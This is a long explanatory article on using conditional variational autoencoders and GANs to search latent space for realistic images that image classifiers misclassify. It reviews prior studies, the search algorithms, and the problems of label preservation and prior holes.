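# Conditional variational autoencoders as generators of realistic test images in black-box attacks on image classifiers

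## How a conditional variational autoencoder can be used to test a classifier

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a neural network that learns from labelled images how to produce new images of a chosen class. One of its two parts, the decoder, turns a class label and a short list of numbers into an image. Given the label "seven" and twenty numbers, for example, it produces an image of a seven whose slant and stroke depend on those numbers. The decoder can generate test images for an image classifier, a program that takes an image and returns a class, usually with a score for every class it covers. An evaluator needs realistic images that the classifier gets wrong to judge how far to rely on it, and can use a CVAE to search for them by varying the short list of numbers instead of the pixels.

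Images that cause such errors are called adversarial examples. The usual definition starts from a real image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from attackers who query them, uses a clean image x₀ that the classifier gets right and a perturbation budget ε. An adversarial example is then an image x that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. If ε is small enough, a person cannot see any difference between the two images.

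Pixel distance is a crude measure of how alike two images look. Doersch (2016), in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders*, compares a handwritten 2 with two other images. The same 2 moved half a pixel down and to the right has a squared distance of 0.2693 from the original, while an image that hardly looks like a 2 any more has a squared distance of only 0.0387. A search through a generator can drop the limit on pixel distance and look for unrestricted adversarial examples, which are legitimate images that a classifier gets wrong, however far they are from any original image.

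### What the evaluator can see of the classifier

The search method depends on what information about the classifier is available. In a white-box attack, the searcher has full access to the classifier, including its weights and gradients (the derivatives that show how each pixel affects each score). A black-box attack must work without the weights and gradients. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, divides black-box attacks by the information they use.

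The attacker gets the most information when the classifier returns its scores, because each query (each image submitted) then shows how close the classifier came to changing its answer. Often the classifier returns only the winning label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) treats this as the most realistic threat and puts the number of queries needed at up to tens of thousands, many of them nearly identical. In the last case, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different model to which they have full access, and hopes that the target fails on the same images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting strictly, requiring that the attacker send no queries to the target while generating the examples.

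### Why searching the pixels does not work

Suppose the evaluator can see the classifier's scores, has plenty of queries, and tries random images. The standard small test case is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels per pixel. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) point out that there are 256 to the power 28 × 28 possible images in this format, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. They put the chance of drawing a realistic one at close to zero.

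A rough calculation shows how unlikely random pixels are to form a realistic digit. Most of an MNIST image is black background. Suppose that, for some digit, 400 particular pixels must fall in the darkest tenth of the brightness range. If every pixel is drawn independently and uniformly, the probability of getting the background alone right is 0.1 to the power 400, or one in 10⁴⁰⁰. The strokes are even harder to get right because their pixels depend on one another. Doersch gives the example that if the left half of an image holds the left half of a 5, the right half cannot hold half of a 0.

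The classifier's scores measure how it responds to an image, not whether the image looks like a digit, so a search that starts from random pixels and follows the scores is not guided toward realistic digits. Starting from a real image and changing it slightly keeps the result realistic, but it limits the search to images close to those the evaluator already has. The evaluator would like to move freely among images that all look roughly like handwriting.

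### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the network that makes this possible, the variational autoencoder (VAE). The original version did not use labels. A VAE assumes that each image arises from a small number of underlying factors. For a handwritten digit, these include which digit it is, its slant and the thickness of the pen. The VAE represents such factors with a latent vector z, a list of perhaps twenty numbers. The designer doesn't assign a meaning to each number, but only specifies that it comes from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The decoder learns during training to turn these numbers into slants and strokes.

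Given a latent vector z, the decoder returns a probability distribution over images, p(x | z), typically one brightness distribution for each pixel. Ideally, one would adjust the decoder's weights to make the training images as probable as possible, averaged over all latent vectors. But for nearly every z, the probability of a given training image is practically zero, so estimating the average would take an enormous number of draws.

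The encoder is the way round this. It takes an image x and returns a distribution q(z | x) over the latent vectors that are likely to have produced it. In practice it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of z. Encoder and decoder then train together to maximise

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ),

where E stands for the average over latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the standard Gaussian. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) gives the usual name for the right-hand side, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. It falls short of log p(x) by exactly the amount by which the encoder's distribution differs from the true distribution of z given x, so a better encoder makes for a tighter bound.

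The first term on the right is the reconstruction term. It measures how closely an image matches the result of encoding it, drawing a z, and decoding that z. If the decoder models each pixel as a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the term is, up to a constant, minus the squared pixel error divided by twice the squared spread. Doersch notes that the choice of spread therefore sets the balance between the two terms. A smaller spread puts more weight on faithful reconstruction.

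The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they are equal. For Gaussians it has a closed form, which Kingma and Welling derive in an appendix. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured against the standard Gaussian, it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then KL = ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The shifted mean contributes 0.50 and the narrower spread 0.32. Twenty such coordinates would give a total of a little over 16 nats. One can read the KL as the amount of information z carries about the image. The training objective subtracts the KL, so encoding a detail is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL.

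Training uses gradients, which cannot be computed through a random draw of z. Kingma and Welling therefore draw ε from a standard Gaussian and compute z = μ + σε. If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, then z is 0.7. Raising μ by 0.1 with the same ε raises z by 0.1, so the training procedure can calculate how a change in the encoder would have changed the result. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough as long as they processed around 100 images at a time.

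To generate new images, the tester discards the encoder, draws z from the standard Gaussian and decodes it. This works because the KL term has kept the codes of the training images in roughly the region where such draws fall. Byun and colleagues stacked a second CVAE on the first to improve the match.

A VAE can generate realistic images, but not reliably. Doersch trained one on MNIST and found most of its digits quite realistic, but a significant number lay between two digits, such as one that was partly a 7 and partly a 9. This happens because the decoder is a smooth function of a continuous input, so its output has to pass through intermediate shapes as it changes from one digit to another. *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022), a tutorial that uses a twenty-number latent vector, reports very uneven quality, with one sample excellent and another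 not recognisable as a digit. Its images also had specks of noise when the final pixels were drawn at random, because the decoder treats neighbouring pixels as independent. From here on, "the decoder's output" means its pixel values before any random draw, so the same latent vector always gives the same image.

The length of z seems to matter little over a wide range. In Doersch's trials, fewer than four numbers gave noticeably worse digits, 1,000 still gave good ones, and 10,000 gave worse ones again. A short z is useful to an evaluator, who can search over twenty numbers instead of 784 pixels.

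### Adding the label

A plain VAE produces an image of something, and a person then has to say of what. A CVAE removes this step by giving the label y to both networks, usually as a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the position of the class and 0 elsewhere. The encoder becomes q(z | x, y), the decoder becomes p(x | z, y), and the objective changes only by the added condition:

log p(x | y) ≥ E[ log p(x | z, y) ] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | y) ).

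After training, G(z, y) denotes the image that the decoder returns for latent vector z and class y.

The construction has two sources. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, built a VAE with a separate class variable in order to train classifiers from few labels, and found that it separated the class of a digit from the style of the handwriting. The name CVAE comes from Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, whose condition was itself an image. (They write x for the condition and y for the output, the reverse of the notation here.) In one experiment they gave the network one quadrant of a digit and it filled in the other three. Different draws of z gave different completions, and sometimes the digit changed from a 3 to a 5 or from a 4 to a 9. This could happen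 because a quadrant does not fix the class of the digit, whereas a class label is supposed to.

In the objective above, the prior p(z | y) depends on the label, so each class has its own Gaussian, with a mean and a spread that the network learns. Sohn and colleagues and the 2022 tutorial define the model this way. Kingma and colleagues, like Doersch, instead use one standard Gaussian for all classes, p(z | y) = p(z), a simplification that Sohn and colleagues explicitly allow. Byun and colleagues write the prior as dependent on the label, which they call c, but draw their latent vectors from a single standard Gaussian when they generate test images.

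With one shared Gaussian prior, storing the class in z raises the KL term. If the ten digits are equally common and z reveals the digit completely, the increase is at least ln 10, about 2.3 nats per image on average, and the decoder doesn't benefit because it already has y. Training therefore favours leaving the class to y and using z for style. With a separate Gaussian for each class, the encoder could put the threes in one region and the eights in another without this penalty, so training would no longer discourage storing the class in z. A shared Gaussian also lets an evaluator keep z fixed, change y, and expect another digit in similar handwriting. It also makes a latent vector that is typical for one class typical for all of them, which simplifies any rule about how far the search may go.

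This method works only if the labels are informative. The 2022 tutorial presents a row of generated digits for each label and treats the clean rows as evidence that the network used the label. It also notes that if the labels had been random during training, the network would have learned to ignore them.

### Two meanings of "prior"

Papers on this subject use the word "prior" in two senses and switch between them without warning. The latent prior is the distribution over z, usually the standard Gaussian, which makes some latent vectors more likely than others. In the phrase "generator as prior", the prior is the decoder itself, which is used to confine a search to images it can produce.

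A search for test images can use only the generator as its prior, accepting any image the decoder produces, or it can also favor latent vectors that are likely under the latent prior. An example from Byun and colleagues shows the difference. With a two-number latent vector, the standard Gaussian has density 0.0585 at the point (1, 1) and about 0.00002 at (3, 3), a factor of roughly 3,000. Both points decode to some image, so the first kind of search may visit either, but the second would almost never go to (3, 3). Few training images had codes near (3, 3), so the decoder was trained little on that region and its images there are more likely to look wrong. Confining a search to the decoder's output does not establish that the images are realistic, even those from the well-trained region.

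### The search loop

With a trained decoder and a classifier that answers queries, the test proceeds as follows.

1. Fix the class y that the image should show.
2. Choose a latent vector z, for instance by drawing it from the latent prior.
3. Decode it to obtain the image G(z, y).
4. Submit the image to the classifier. This is one query.
5. Compute the margin, which is the classifier's score for y minus its highest score for any other class.
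6. If the margin is negative, the classifier has chosen another class: keep the image together with its label y. Otherwise use the margin to choose the next z, and return to step 3.

A margin of 0.9 means that the classifier is far from an error, and a margin of 0.02 means that it nearly made one. The margin can therefore guide the search towards errors, so the search doesn't have to rely on chance. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) use this quantity, computed from scores that add up to 1, in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. Attackers who alter pixels use it too. In *Dashed Line Defense*, the score-based attacker minimises a margin loss within a fixed number of queries, but over images near x₀.

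Step 6 leaves open how to choose the next z, and there are many ways. Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. They begin with a latent vector whose image the classifier gets right, and make 25 slightly altered copies by adding Gaussian noise. In each round they decode and query all 25, keep the 10 with the lowest margins, and fill the vacant places with offspring. An offspring takes the first part of its vector from one survivor and the rest from another, plus fresh noise. If a round brings no improvement they double the size of the noise, and when the margin improves they return it to its starting value. They also clip each vector to the range of values observed when the generator was trained, as a guard against unrealistic images. The search stops at the first negative margin or after 250 rounds, so a single failure can cost up to about 6,250 queries. (Their VAEs had no label input.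 They started from the code of a real test image and took the intended class from there, but the loop is otherwise the same.)

If the classifier returns only labels, the evaluator can see only whether the margin is negative. The simpler of the two methods that Byun and colleagues tried works in this case. They draw a class at random, draw a latent vector from the standard Gaussian, and decode it into an image. They keep the image if the predicted label differs from the intended one, unless its latent vector is too close to one already kept for the same class. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones. An evaluator who cannot query the classifier at all can run the whole loop against a surrogate and submit the resulting images, though the real target may classify them correctly.

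The following numerical example of one search is entirely invented, including the decoder, the classifier and the scores. The latent vector has only two coordinates so that it fits on the page. The evaluator asks for an image of a 4.

| Query | Latent vector z | Score for 4 | Highest other score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.93 | 0.04 (for 9) | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.70 | 0.26 (for 9) | 0.44 |
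| 3 | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.41 | 0.55 (for 9) | −0.14 |

The first image is an ordinary 4 with an open top. The evaluator adds a trial step of (0.6, 0.3) to z, and in the second image the two upper strokes lean towards each other. The margin has halved, so the evaluator takes the same step again. In the third image the strokes nearly touch, and the classifier labels it 9. The last latent vector is still quite ordinary, since the standard Gaussian's density there is 37 per cent of its peak value. An evaluator with label-only access would have received the labels 4, 4 and 9, so the second query would not have shown that the first step had reduced the margin.

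### What the label contributes, and when it fails

Software testers call the problem of determining the correct output the oracle problem. In the example, the evaluator asked for a 4, so 4 is the expected output, and the third query counts as an error without anyone having looked at the image. This saves a lot of labour when a test needs thousands of images, but it works only if G(z, 4) does show a 4. If the strokes in the third image had met, most people would have read it as a 9, and the mistake would have been the decoder's rather than the classifier's.

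Maryam and colleagues distinguish two ways a generated image can fail as a test. It can be invalid, meaning that people don't recognise it as belonging to the task's domain (here, handwritten digits), or it can lose its label, meaning that people don't see the class it was meant to show. The researchers illustrate the difference with three images that a digit classifier got wrong. People read the first as a 9, as intended, so it is valid and keeps its label. People recognise the second as a digit, but not the intended one, so it is valid but has lost its label. People don't recognise the third as a digit, so it is invalid. Only the first is clear evidence against the classifier. The researchers use human judgements because, they argue, existing automatic checks test only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label still applies.

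Failures of label preservation are a bigger problem for this method than their frequency among random samples would suggest, because the search selects for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the decoder draws the wrong digit in 1 per cent of cases, and that the classifier identifies all of those digits correctly but misclassifies 1 per cent of the properly drawn ones. Out of 10,000 images, 100 show the wrong digit, and all of them have a negative margin. The classifier gets 99 of the other 9,900 wrong. The test therefore reports 199 failures, about half of which are the decoder's errors. If the classifier misclassified only 0.1 per cent of the properly drawn digits, the decoder's share would rise to about 91 per cent. A guided search could make the problem worse, because reducing the margin moves the search towards the borders between classes, where the decoder is also most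 likely to draw something ambiguous.

So someone has to look at the images that the loop returns. Byun and colleagues had people check each pair of image and label. They argue that this still saves work, because answering yes or no to a proposed label is much simpler than labelling an image from scratch, especially when there are many classes.

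## The first searches through a generator's latent space, 2017 and 2018

Searching latent vectors instead of pixels goes back to two studies, both of which used a generative adversarial network (GAN) rather than a CVAE. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from a real image and looked for a similar one that the classifier labelled differently. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, started from a random latent vector and a chosen class.

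A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a latent vector into an image. The other network, the critic or discriminator, receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to make that harder. Both studies used the Wasserstein version (WGAN), in which the critic C gives every image a score. Leaving aside a penalty term that steadies the training, the objective is

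min over G, max over C: E[ C(x) ] − E[ C(G(z)) ].

Training the critic widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and training the generator narrows it. Neither network maps an image back to a latent vector, so a GAN has no equivalent of a VAE's encoder. A search that starts from a random latent vector does not need an encoder, but Zhao and colleagues wanted to start from a real image.

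### Widening shells around a real image

Zhao and colleagues objected to small pixel perturbations because a classifier is unlikely to meet such images in use. They wanted the nearest misclassified image as measured in latent space, where a short step might thicken a stroke instead of adding noise. To find the starting point for a given image, they trained a third network, the inverter I, to minimise

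E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + E‖z − I(G(z))‖.

The first term compares a real image with the image produced by inverting and decoding it. The second decodes a latent vector drawn from the Gaussian prior and measures how far the inverter's output for the decoded image is from that vector. The second term keeps the inverter's outputs in the region of latent space that the generator was trained on.

The search then runs as follows.

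1. Submit the real image x to the classifier and record its answer. Compute I(x) and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random latent vectors whose distance from I(x) lies between r and r + Δr.
3. Decode all N vectors and submit the images.
4. If every answer matches the answer for x, increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, take the images with a different answer and return the one whose latent vector is closest to I(x).

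Each round covers a thin shell just outside the previous one. The search needs only the classifier's label, not its scores or gradients, so Zhao and colleagues could also test it on a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), which has no gradients.

The method needs many queries, though. For images, Zhao and colleagues set Δr to 0.01 and N to 5,000. The failures they found for LeNet, a small neural network for digits, lay on average 1.61 from the starting point. Reaching that distance takes 161 shells, or about 805,000 queries for one image, whereas the genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues uses at most about 6,250. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a coarse-to-fine version, which samples a wide range first. Whenever it finds a failure, it shrinks the outer radius to that failure's distance. If it finds none, it raises the inner radius to the midpoint of the range. In the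 last phase, it steps inwards shell by shell until several shells in a row contain no failure. This version ran about four times as fast with similar results. If it reduces queries by a similar factor, it still needs around 200,000 per image. In both versions, the distance found is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, because 5,000 random directions cover very little of a shell in 64 dimensions.

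### What Zhao and colleagues found, and what they did not ask

They tried the method on two image datasets and, with a different generator, on English sentences. For MNIST they used a 64-number latent vector and attacked a random forest with 90.45 per cent test accuracy and LeNet with 98.71 per cent. The second dataset was colour photographs of churches and towers from LSUN, a large collection of scenes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For these they used a 128-number latent vector and attacked a classifier that was right only 71.3 per cent of the time.

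On 100 MNIST test images, the random forest failed at an average distance of 1.24, compared with 1.61 for LeNet, and LeNet's failure was farther away for 78 per cent of the images. Both distances are short, since two random draws from a 64-dimensional standard Gaussian are typically about 11 apart. Across 80 further classifiers, the average distance rose with test accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the distance could help to compare classifiers even without labelled test data.

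They also ran a small pilot study with people, using 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. People said the generated digits looked handwritten in 88 per cent of answers for the random forest's failures and 71 per cent for LeNet's. When asked which of the two was closer to the original, 87 per cent chose the random forest's. People preferred the changes made through the generator to those of a standard attack that adds gradient-based noise to the pixels 78 per cent of the time.

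None of these questions asked which digit people saw, so the pilot is evidence of validity but provides little evidence of label preservation. This matters because the search stops when the classifier's answer changes, whether or not the new answer is wrong. Even a perfect classifier would change its answer once the 4 had really become a 9, and the algorithm would return that image as a failure. In the LSUN results, the search turned "church" into "tower" by sharpening roofs and narrowing buildings, but it also changed a tree into a tower, and a classifier that then answers "tower" may well be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small latent steps preserve the class, and that they saw this assumption fail in some cases. The search also tends to move further from I(x) as classifiers improve, so the assumption is weakest for the classifiers that an evaluator would most like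 to test.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song and colleagues put human judgement into the definition itself. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label that people give to an image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

The set contains all the usual adversarial examples made by small perturbations, as well as many others. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also manufacture a new one with a different font and size that people still read as a stop sign.

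Some later papers use the term more narrowly. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) requires the latent vector to lie close to another whose image the classifier labels correctly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires an original image, and people must rate the altered images about as unmodified as real ones. This definition excludes images generated from scratch, which Song and colleagues introduced the term to describe.

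To produce such images, Song and colleagues trained an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator takes a class label as well as a latent vector, so it plays the part of G(z, y), and a third network, the auxiliary classifier c, learns to predict the class of both real and generated images. Suppose the evaluator wants an image of class y that the classifier takes for class t. The attack draws a random latent vector z⁰ and searches for the z that minimises

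−log f(t | G(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − δ, 0 ) − λ₂ · log c(y | G(z, y)).

Here f(t | ·) and c(y | ·) are the two classifiers' confidences in classes t and y, respectively, m is the length of the latent vector, δ is a small allowance, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

The first term falls as the target's confidence in the wrong class t rises. Without it, nothing would push the search away from ordinary images that the target classifies correctly.

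The second term keeps z near its random start. With δ = 0.1, a coordinate can move by 0.1 without penalty, while a move of 0.3 adds 0.2 to the sum. Song and colleagues included this term because without it the search might end at the same image for a given class every time.

The third term penalises images that the auxiliary classifier no longer recognises as class y. It is meant to stop the search from succeeding by drawing an actual 9 when the evaluator asked for a 4. Song and colleagues set the term's weight, λ₂, to 100 for their photographs but to 0 in every MNIST run. In those runs, only the generator's label input and the pull towards z⁰ constrained the image's class.

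### Success rates against defended classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked classifiers designed to withstand perturbations. Some had a certified defence, a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer for a given share of images. The rest had undergone adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier sorted into female and male). Song and colleagues took the MNIST classifiers from other researchers and trained the other two themselves.

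| Classifier | Dataset | Success of perturbations (%) | Success of latent search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, by Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | at most 35.0 | 86.6 |
| Certified, by Kolter and Wong | MNIST | at most 5.8 | 88.8 |
| Adversarially trained, by Madry and colleagues | MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | CelebA | 20.5 | 91.1 |

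The column for perturbations gives the share of images on which an attack succeeds, or an upper bound on that share. The column for the latent search gives the share of returned images in which people saw the intended class. Every returned image fools the classifier, because the search restarts from a new z⁰ whenever it fails. A rate of 88.8 per cent therefore shows that certified classifiers make many mistakes on legible digits outside the range of their certificates, but not that they fail on 88.8 per cent of anything an evaluator would recognise as a test set. Song and colleagues say that this does not break the certified defences, whose guarantees do not cover such images.

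Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the images. Five workers saw each image and picked a class, or "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or fitted no class, and the majority choice became the label. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6 per cent of the time. The generated images were harder to label. All five workers agreed on more than 40 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the dataset, so many of the labels came from split votes.

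The confirmation rates for the digit 1 were also much lower than the overall figures. People confirmed only 48.3 per cent of the intended 1s that fooled the first certified classifier and 57.3 per cent of those that fooled the second, compared with 85 per cent or more for most other digits. An evaluator who trusted the generator's label would have counted about twice as many classifier errors on the digit 1 as people could confirm.

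A legible digit can still look artificial, so Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a real one and asked people to pick out the synthetic one. People were right 76.8 per cent of the time for images made against the first certified classifier and 78.2 per cent for the second, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For images made with perturbations large enough to reach similar success rates, the figures were 92.9 and 87.6 per cent. The latent search therefore made more realistic images than large perturbations did, but people could still usually tell them from real ones. Fazlija and colleagues list this study among several whose human evaluations gave no statistically significant evidence about how authentic the images look. That criticism applies more to the pairing test than to the class labels, which cover 10,000 images for each certified classifier.

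### Can a second classifier stand in for a person?

Wang and colleagues object that the auxiliary classifier c cannot replace human evaluation, slow as it is to label tens of thousands of images, because c still classifying an image as a 4 does not guarantee that the image looks realistic to a person. A classifier has to choose one of its classes for any input, and earlier work had shown that networks will confidently assign a class to patterns that people do not recognise as anything.

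Song and colleagues had hoped that the mistakes of c would be relatively uncorrelated with those of the target, and a transfer test gives this some support. They took the images that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those that people had confirmed, and gave them to other classifiers. The same network without adversarial training labelled 95.1 per cent correctly. But the test included only images that people had approved, and the objection is about the others. Their main answer to it was human labelling, which meant that c could steer the search but did not determine whether an image counted as a success.

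Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think the classifier is more likely to be at fault than the generator. For a random linear map with bounded, independent entries, they prove an upper limit on how far a small change to the input can move the average output. The limit rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, and a classifier has the reverse, so a small step in z should change the classifier's scores more than it changes the image. They concede that trained networks are neither random nor linear. The bound also concerns the average change per pixel, and changing a few pixels is enough to close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9. The result for the digit 1 is a better guide to how often the generator is at fault.

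### Gradients or queries

Only the search of Zhao and colleagues is a black-box attack as it stands. Song and colleagues minimise their loss by gradient descent, with 100 to 500 steps from each starting point, and each step needs the derivative of the target's output with respect to z. By the chain rule, this is the product of the derivative of the generated pixels with respect to z and the derivative of the target's output with respect to those pixels. The evaluator owns the generator and can always compute the first, but the second requires access to the target's weights.

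Their evidence for the black-box case comes from the transfer test and is modest. The two certified classifiers correctly labelled 77.1 and 84.3 per cent of the confirmed images, compared with 95.8 and 98.2 per cent of ordinary digits. Adding a small trainable noise pattern to the generated images lowered accuracy further in most cases, to 63.0 per cent for the second classifier.

However, the loss does not depend on gradients, so an evaluator who receives scores can compute all three terms and minimise their sum by trial and error. Only the first term requires queries, because the other two involve only the latent vector and the evaluator's own networks. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) adopts the setting of Song and colleagues in this way, using a fixed class-conditional generator and queries alone.

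### What changes with a CVAE

A CVAE makes the inverter unnecessary. Its encoder maps an image and its label to a mean μ, which can serve as the starting point, and *SINVAD* (2020) proposes searching the latent space of a VAE whose encoder provides this mapping. The encoder and decoder train together on one objective, whereas Zhao and colleagues had to fit their inverter to the generator and balance the capacities of three networks. They also found that adjusting the inverter's latent vector further could improve the results. However, a CVAE's encoder needs the starting image's label, while their method worked on unlabelled data.

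An encoder does not reconstruct images exactly either. The shell algorithm compares the classifier's label for the real image x with its labels for decoded images. If the classifier labels the decoded copy of x differently from x itself, the first shell will return a "failure" caused by poor reconstruction. An evaluator can catch this with one extra query by submitting the decoded copy before the search begins.

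A CVAE's decoder can directly replace the generator in Song and colleagues' scheme because it also accepts a class label. A CVAE has no auxiliary classifier, so the evaluator must train one separately or omit the third term, as in the MNIST runs.

VAEs are also more stable to train than GANs, according to *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025). Shirvani (2026) writes in *Image Generation Models* that if a GAN's generator trains for too long against an unchanged critic, it starts to map many latent vectors to the same image. The test then misses whole kinds of image and any failures among them. Shirvani notes, though, that large gradients can also destabilise VAE training. GANs have improved since 2018, so stability is now a weaker argument for CVAEs. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the gradient penalty both early studies used does not make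 training converge, because it pushes the critic to slope even after the generator has matched the data. With a different loss and two other penalties, their GAN trained stably and produced all 1,000 kinds of image in a standard test of variety.

The main drawback of a CVAE is blur, which Zhao and colleagues gave as their reason for choosing GANs. Shirvani traces the blur to the squared pixel error that a Gaussian decoder minimises. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of the training images with nearly the same latent vector and white (1) in the other half. If the decoder outputs either 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.5. If it outputs a grey 0.5, the error is 0.25, so training favours grey even though the pixel is never grey in the real images. A GAN's critic would learn to treat such grey as a sign of a generated image. The survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) still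 finds that VAEs generally produce less realistic images than GANs and diffusion models. When a classifier trained on sharp photographs fails on a CVAE's output, the evaluator therefore has to ask whether the image's content or merely its blur caused the failure.

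## Whether decoded images stay on the data manifold

Images such as handwritten digits vary in only a few ways, so researchers assume that the real images of a dataset lie near a low-dimensional set, the data manifold. A search that never left this set would find only images that could have come from the dataset. The usual reason for trusting a decoder's images, despite some blur, is the argument that a search of the latent space stays on the manifold.

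1. Every candidate image has the form G(z, y), so it lies in the decoder's range, the set of all images that the decoder can produce.
2. Training has made the decoder good at reproducing real images.
3. Every candidate therefore resembles a real image, and one of class y.

Step 1 is true by construction. With a 32-number latent vector, the decoder's range for each class has at most 32 dimensions, so it excludes almost all of the 784-dimensional pixel space. Step 2 holds to a degree that the evaluator can measure as reconstruction error.

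Step 3 does not follow from the other two. Training brings the decoder's range close to every real image, but the range can still include points far from any real image. The search needs every point in the range to be close to a real one. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) argues that because a generative model approximates the data manifold, the images made with it lie in the manifold. However, the paper also calls these images approximations and acknowledges that true on-manifold examples are hard to obtain.

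The test reports failures that should not count when the classifier mislabels unrealistic images from the decoder, and it misses failures on realistic images that the decoder cannot produce.

### Regions the decoder never learned

During training, the decoder receives latent vectors from the encoder, not from the Gaussian prior. Averaging the encoder's distributions over the N training images gives what *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) and other works call the aggregate posterior:

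q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z | xᵢ).

An evaluator who draws from the prior p(z) can expect good images only where q(z) also puts some probability. The KL term in the training objective pushes the two distributions together, but it does something else as well. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) splits its average over the training images into two parts:

average KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) + I(x; z).

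Averaged over the data, the KL term in the training objective is the sum of two parts. The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much a latent vector reveals about the image it came from, and the other part measures the mismatch between q(z) and p(z). Trained models usually still show this mismatch, and more training may not help. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that it can persist even at a global optimum of the objective.

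*D2C* (2021), which combines a VAE with a diffusion model, defines a "prior hole" as a region with a large probability δ under the prior and a small probability ε under the aggregate posterior. If δ is 0.05, ε is 1 in 60,000 and the training set has 60,000 images, one in 20 of the evaluator's draws from the prior lands in a region from which the decoder received about one latent vector per pass through the data. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) describes a VAE trained only on the digits 0 and 1, with latent vectors confined to the surface of a sphere. The two digits left a hole between them, and when the encoder processed images of 9s, which were not in the training data, their codes concentrated there. The decoder had never learned to draw a 9, so a search in that region would return images based only on what it had learned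 from 0s and 1s.

In a CVAE, the prior has to match the codes of each class separately. The decoder receives z and y together, so a region full of codes for 3s is still a hole for 1s if no 1 was encoded there. Comparing the prior with the pooled codes of all classes would not reveal that hole.

There are several remedies. Byun and colleagues trained a second CVAE on the codes of the first. *Resampled Priors* uses a learned rule to reject draws from the prior that have low density under the aggregate posterior. *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (2020) trains a classifier to tell encoded vectors from prior draws and uses it to reweight the prior. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) changes the VAE itself, and its plots of pairs of latent coordinates show no holes on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour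 photographs in ten classes. The ordinary VAE in that comparison had another problem on CIFAR-10. For most of the ten coordinates plotted, its encoder ignored the image and returned the prior. These coordinates give the decoder no information, so a search along them wastes queries on nearly identical images.

Using q(z) itself as the prior would be simpler, but *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* notes that computing it usually takes too much computation, because it averages over the whole dataset. But drawing from q(z) takes little computation. The evaluator picks a training image of the desired class, encodes it and draws from the resulting distribution. This starts the search in a region the decoder has learned, although later steps can still leave it.

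### Separate kinds of image in one connected space

Suppose z₁ decodes to a plain 7 and z₂ to a 7 with a bar across the stem. Along the line from z₁ to z₂, the bar may fade in as a grey smear that a pen would not make. The label input of a CVAE can separate 7s from 9s but not these two kinds of 7, which share a label.

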